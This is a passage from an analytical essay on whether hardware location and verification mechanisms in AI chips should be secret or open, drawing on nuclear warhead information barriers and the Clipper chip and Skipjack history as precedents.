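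The comparison adds up (*M* − *T*)² / *T* over the 12 bins. If the template has *T* = 20,000 counts in a bin and the object has *M* = 20,300, that bin adds 300² / 20,000 = 4.5. The object passes if the total is below a limit that the two states negotiate.

Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for the tests. They used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and, as the fake, the same cobalt with a weak caesium source added. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. That shows the old processor is powerful enough for the job, though a real warhead inside its container would be a harder test.

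They favor old hardware partly because it is small enough to check. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 processor, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a transistor-by-transistor replica, so an inspector can compare a sample with a design that thousands of people know. The detector's program takes up about 4,000 bytes and uses less than 1,500 bytes of working memory, which leaves little room to hide anything.

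The other part of the argument is the chip's age. A saboteur in the 1970s could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead detector that nobody would design for another forty years. This argument doesn't require reading the circuit, but the chip must really be old. A state could make a new chip, hide something in it and print an old date on the package. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the circuit with high-resolution X-rays or finding a way to confirm the chip's age.

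The rest of the device needs checking too. Kütt and Glaser published their designs for the cards that connect the detector, but one card contains a ready-made high-voltage supply. They chose it for safety and say ordinary parts could replace it. They are also considering punched cards for the program and the template, because people can see the holes.

Researchers are still looking for ways to authenticate more modern instruments. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test an instrument's hardware and software together. A tester gives many unusual inputs to two systems that should behave alike and looks for differences. This could expose a swapped part or altered settings, but it would be very unlikely to find a switch that responds only to one secret number. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring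 and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 follow-up on gamma-ray detectors.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

| | Seismic station | Information barrier | AI chip mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in use | Few | Few | Up to hundreds of thousands in one data centre |
| Who has it between checks | The host, under concrete | Both sides can guard it | The host |
| How long it operates | Years | Minutes or hours at a time | Years |
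| What it might leak | Anything its maker hid in the data | Warhead design | AI models and their users' data |
| Could it disable the host's equipment? | No | No | Yes, if it controls the chip |

The seismic station is the closest match to a mechanism in an AI chip, because it would have worked unattended on the host's territory and protected a key from the people around it. But engineers could bury the station in concrete, while an AI chip needs cooling, a lot of power and fast connections to other chips. The station was also separate from Soviet equipment, so at worst it could have leaked information or supported a false accusation. A mechanism inside an AI chip could also switch off a machine that the host depends on, so the host has more to certify.

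A simple information barrier was plausible because inspectors and hosts could choose the unit together, watch the measurement and lock the device away between visits. Nobody can supervise 100,000 chips that closely for years, so states would have to rely more on tamper protection and random samples.

The chips are also far more complex, with Nvidia's H100 having about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502. A vintage processor could not keep up with the traffic that a guarantee processor has to read, and it would be a poor choice even for location pings. At 1 MHz it would probably need many seconds to compute a modern signature, so a smuggler could speed up the processor slightly to hide the extra time a ping takes to travel a long distance, as with chip fingerprinting. Designers of chip mechanisms can still follow Kütt and Glaser in keeping the trusted part as small as possible,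 but they cannot rely on the part's age, because they would be making it after both states knew its purpose.

Publishing a design is also riskier for a chip mechanism than for a warhead detector. The detector's one likely attacker is the host, which has to know the design anyway to certify it, so publishing the plans adds little risk for the inspector. Smugglers could use the published plans of a chip mechanism even if no treaty ever came into force. Nuclear engineers never had to weigh that risk against the benefit of a rival's trust.

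According to Anderson, American nuclear laboratories began publishing their work on authentication codes and subliminal channels in the early 1980s, and found that public review was worth more than hiding a security system's general design from an opponent. They still kept many details secret, such as which of a site's fifty buildings housed the guards who would respond to an alarm. A regulator who published a chip's protocol but hid the rules that trigger an investigation would be making a similar choice.

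Kütt and Glaser blame distrust of hardware and software for keeping warhead measurements out of arms control. But they also wanted a device ready for the "next window of opportunity" for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and governments that were not negotiating such cuts had little reason to finish one. The thirty years without an accepted information barrier therefore do not prove that rivals will never trust a shared device.

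## Whether secrecy now rules out openness later

A government can publish a secret design later, but it can't undo publication. Nobody knows whether Washington and Beijing will ever agree to check each other's AI chips. If they don't, publishing the design today would help smugglers without gaining anything from Beijing. A cautious regulator might therefore start with a secret design and publish it if treaty talks begin.

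Delaying publication also reduces the harm it does. Old chips lose value every year, and attackers gradually work out the design anyway, so smugglers would gain less from the plans in 2032 than in 2028. Secrecy is also less useful once a treaty is in force. Aarne and Petrie point out that the main attackers would then be the member states, which would already know how the oversight of chip production worked.

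Keeping the design secret now and opening it later works only if openness is still possible when talks with the rival state begin. By then, chips all over the world may depend on the hidden details. Part of the design may belong to a supplier or be classified. The engineers may have left without writing down why they made their choices, and the rival may distrust any design based on a device it could not inspect.

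### Chips already in use

Suppose the United States requires a closed mechanism from 2028 and switches to an open one in 2031. If the new mechanism has a new root of trust, the government can publish the new design and keep the old one secret, but chips sold before 2031 will stay closed. If the new mechanism reuses the old root of trust, publishing it will also give smugglers the plans for the older chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, makes a related complaint that older chips could keep their vulnerabilities after the rules change.

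How much this matters depends on how much of the world's computing power the older chips still supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a research group's overview of the market. If sales had always grown at that rate, every nine months would add as much computing power as all the years before. The older chips' share would halve every nine months, and *t* months after the switch it would be

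2^(−*t*/9)

After 36 months that is one sixteenth, or about 6 percent. Slower growth would leave the older chips with a larger share:

| Time since the switch | Sales double every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 years | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 years | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

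The formula also assumes that the total stock grows as fast as sales. That is roughly true now, since Epoch AI found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It assumes that nobody retires old chips, although retirements would only make the old share fall faster. The most doubtful assumption is that every chip sold after the switch has the open design. If a fifth of the new computing power still came from closed chips, they would supply 25 percent of the total after three years instead of 6 percent.

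Even 6 percent could be a lot of computing. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the current growth rate it would have about 38 million by January 2027. If a switch happened then, the older chips' share would be down to 6 percent by 2030, but all 38 million would still exist. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed earlier in 2026 had the power of about 700,000 H100s, so the older chips could fill more than fifty like it. Epoch AI put the largest training run then known at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which one such data centre could repeat in three weeks if its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. (Few chips sold before 2027 have a location mechanism of any kind, open or closed. A later switch would leave behind a larger stock,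 and most of it might be closed.)

Under mutual verification, China would worry most about old chips in America, because about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 percent in China.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about leftover chips. Better algorithms let an old chip do more each year, but they help new chips too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead. They think an agreement would probably only need to govern the most advanced systems. That is less reassuring if the danger is a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

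They also propose a census of existing chips, based on the makers' records. Owners would then send some of the chips back for new security hardware. The census could find most existing chips because a fairly small number of companies hold the great majority in large data centres. It would miss many smuggled chips because their paperwork is false. A closed mechanism on older chips would therefore make a later agreement more expensive and less complete, but it would not prevent one.

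### What a company may publish

American export rules would not usually stop a chip company from publishing its own unclassified design, because the Export Administration Regulations mostly do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. Journal articles, talks at conferences open to the public and files on public websites all count as publication and generally need no licence. Encryption source code is a partial exception, because anyone who publishes code that uses non-standard cryptography has to notify the government. The chips themselves stay under export control even if their design is public.

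A company would generally need a licence to send unpublished plans for an advanced AI chip to Beijing, and may need one even to show them to a foreign national in the United States.

A company might need a licence to show its design confidentially to a few Chinese inspectors, but not to publish it online. Publication may therefore be legally simpler, even though confidential inspection is safer because smugglers could read a published design.

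The rules can also change. In the early 1990s the United States regulated encryption as a munition, so a programmer needed an arms licence even to offer free encryption software for download, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government relaxed those rules by the end of the decade. It could tighten the current rules if it decided that a chip mechanism's plans were too useful to smugglers.

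Classified technology is much harder to open. The company that builds it cannot publish it until the government declassifies it, and an employee who leaks it may go to prison. The government can share classified information with foreign states, but normally only with allies. A chip maker that used tamper sensors from an American weapons programme might never be able to show them to China.

Contracts can have a similar effect. Chip companies license ready-made blocks of circuitry from suppliers, and factories reveal manufacturing details only under confidentiality agreements. A chip maker can publish its own source code but needs the supplier's permission to publish the rest. If it waits to ask until a treaty depends on the answer, the supplier can charge a great deal. Publishing the TETRA radio ciphers in 2024 was easier because the European body responsible for TETRA could make the decision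 itself.

### The Clipper chip

The closest precedent for opening a secret security device is the Clipper chip, which Nvidia cited when it denied that its own chips had backdoors. In 1992 AT&T announced a device to encrypt telephone calls. According to Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could still tap, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

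The government announced the chip in April 1993. It also offered manufacturers an incentive, since products with the new chip could be exported freely while other strong encryption needed a licence. The system worked like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a session key, a temporary key for one call, and use it with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own permanent key. It adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypts the whole package with a key that all the chips share. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
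3. The chip at the other end refuses to decrypt the call until it receives a LEAF with a valid checksum.
4. Police who are tapping the line open the LEAF and read the serial number. Two separate agencies each give them one share of that chip's permanent key, and with both shares they can recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Like a location mechanism, the chip had to do something for the government that its owner might want to prevent. The NSA kept Skipjack secret partly to protect this function, since anyone who knew how the cipher worked could build a telephone that worked with Clipper telephones but sent no usable LEAF. The NSA also feared that publishing the cipher would reveal techniques it used to protect classified information, so it classified Skipjack as secret and barred its release to foreigners.

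To reassure the public, the government invited eleven outside experts to examine the Skipjack cipher. They had to obtain security clearances and agree to report their conclusions without revealing the details. Six declined, and the other five first met in June 1993, when the cipher's designer gave them a complete description and explained the reason for each feature.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues published *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993) five weeks later. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so trying every key would take 2²⁴ times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 × 1.5) before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. The reviewers saw no significant risk of a quicker attack and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret.

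Brickell and colleagues also admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years. They had run some tests but had mainly reviewed how the NSA designed and tested the cipher. Their review could therefore be less reassuring to somebody who suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness than to somebody who already trusted it. They left their final judgement on the rest of the system, including the LEAF, for a later report.

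Blaze found a flaw in the LEAF less than a year later. The NSA had given him a newer device, a plug-in computer card containing a version of the chip, and had agreed that he could publish his results. Most details of the LEAF were classified, but Blaze could feed altered LEAFs to the card and see which ones it accepted.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was genuine. It could check only the checksum, which had 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random LEAFs would pass. A cheat could therefore generate random LEAFs until his own chip accepted one, then send that one at the start of the conversation. The other chip would accept it too, but police who decrypted it would find a meaningless key. On Blaze's card the search took roughly 40 minutes, which was too slow for starting a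 phone call but acceptable for encrypting a file.

The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) insisted in its reply that the government had met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. This was true for people who used the chip as intended, but a criminal trying to avoid a wiretap had a reason not to. Hiding the design was meant to protect wiretap access, but Blaze could defeat that access without learning how Skipjack worked.

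Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. The government would have had to guard a growing database of everyone's keys, and customers would have had to buy special hardware even though software could encrypt data almost for free. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites Clipper as a warning against the Chip Security Act. But many of Clipper's critics objected to the wiretapping itself, and a location ping does not let anyone read the owner's data.

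### What opening Skipjack achieved

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) said this was the first time the agency had declassified such information and made it commercially available. The department said it wanted to let companies make software and smartcards that worked with Fortezza, the encryption card that secured its messages. The release covered Skipjack and one related algorithm, and the department stressed that no other classified algorithms were included.

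Schneier (1998) gave a less flattering explanation in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. The NSA could not install the cards fast enough, and the message system did not support any other cipher. The agency had to choose between sending messages unencrypted and putting Skipjack into ordinary software, where people could reverse-engineer it. Once it chose software, there was little point in keeping the cipher classified.

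Outside researchers started analysing Skipjack at once. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists its first results under 25 June, one day after the cipher appeared on NIST's website. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack that breaks a 31-round version slightly faster than trying every key. The attack does not work directly on the full cipher.

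So the five reviewers' main conclusion held up. But the researchers found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a simple way of mixing data, let an ordinary computer break it in seconds. Schneier called the design sound but "very fragile". The published specification did not explain the design choices, so outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had tuned the cipher so carefully that it needed no extra margin or had left the margin thin for some other reason.

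Declassifying Skipjack restored some trust in the cipher, but it came too late to help Clipper. Its effect on commercial interest is harder to judge. American Banker's *Spyrus Sees More Use of Top-Level Encryption* reports that Spyrus, which had supplied 350,000 Fortezza cards to the government, expected declassification to increase use of the technology, but that was a vendor's hope. Schneier would have considered using Skipjack if its key had been longer, and the United States was already holding an open competition for a stronger cipher.

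Publishing Skipjack also did little for the NSA's reputation as a designer, since foreign experts still distrusted the agency when it offered them Simon and Speck. The case is weak evidence about a treaty, though, because nobody in 1998 was asking a rival state to rely on Skipjack.

### Lost reasons and inherited suspicion

In 1993 Skipjack's designer was available to explain every feature. If a company opens a 2028 chip design in 2035, the engineers who designed it may have left. Their successors could only guess at the reasons for their choices, and a suspicious reviewer would have little cause to believe them.

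Losing the reasons for design choices would do the most damage to tamper protection, which no proof can cover. If nobody can explain why a sensor sits where it does, the states may have to redesign the enclosure.

A rival may also distrust a new device because its predecessor was secret. Aarne and Petrie expect that some states may insist on a completely new design, and an earlier secret device would strengthen that demand. The rival might also ask for the old plans to check whether the device had contained a backdoor. Refusing would look suspicious, but sharing the plans could expose older chips still in use.

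A new design need not contain anything from the old, secret one. If both sides draw it up together, the rival can judge it on its merits, as if the secret device had never existed. But suspicion causes delay, and there may be little time. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make most of the advanced chips, and that developing and deploying the mechanisms a treaty needs could take about as long as that period lasts.

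A government that waits for treaty talks before starting an open design might be too late, even if it has published nothing and broken no promises. It could avoid this by developing an open mechanism while the closed one is in use, but it would then be paying for two designs at once.

### Keeping the choice open

Designers can make a later switch to an open design easier by putting secrets only in parts they can replace. The best place is the server, followed by the firmware or a separate security module on the circuit board. Each message should also carry a label showing which version of the mechanism the chip uses, so that the server can handle old and new chips together. The Pentagon's message system had no such label, so the NSA could not introduce an unclassified alternative to Skipjack.

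However, replaceable parts are easier for smugglers to attack. Smugglers can remove a module more easily than a circuit inside the AI chip, and they can use AI to help understand firmware. A cheat might also disguise a new chip as an older, weaker one, so the server would need a record of the version each chip was sold with.

American measures already partly fit this approach, probably for other reasons. Location pings need very little secret hardware, and the June amendment does not call for physical changes to chips for location checks. Much of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs in updatable software and on servers, though nobody can replace its closed root of trust after sale.

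The maker should also avoid components that it may never be allowed to release. It could refuse classified parts and require every supplier to agree in advance to publication on a fixed date or when a treaty takes effect. Some suppliers would charge more and others would refuse, and the maker might have to give up the best tamper protection. It is encouraging that Nvidia helped found Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. The June amendment leaves the question to Commerce and the companies.

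Recording the reasons for each choice takes less work. Engineers would write down the options they considered, the tests they ran and why they rejected the alternatives. Every month the maker could publish a digest of the record, a short number computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. When the maker later released the record, a rival could check it against the digests and confirm that nobody had rewritten it, although the engineers could still have lied when they wrote it.

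The record would be valuable to thieves, because it would list the weaknesses the designers worried about most. The maker would have to guard it as closely as the plans. The consultations and reports that the June amendment requires would preserve some of the reasons for the policy, but not why a particular circuit was designed as it was.

Setting a publication date in advance would commit the government to opening the design even if it later preferred secrecy. The date could be three years after sales of the closed design end. If present growth continued, those chips would by then supply about 6 percent of computing power or less. The maker could publish a cryptographic digest of the complete plans at the start, so that anyone could later check that the released plans matched the originals.

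Smugglers would know the date too, and some might store chips until the plans came out. They would lose money by waiting, since the chips would be at least three years old by then. A bigger problem is that a government can postpone the date. It could make postponement harder by writing the date into law or by giving copies of the plans to several trustees with instructions to publish them, but any trustee could leak the plans early. The June amendment sets no date for publishing a mechanism's design.
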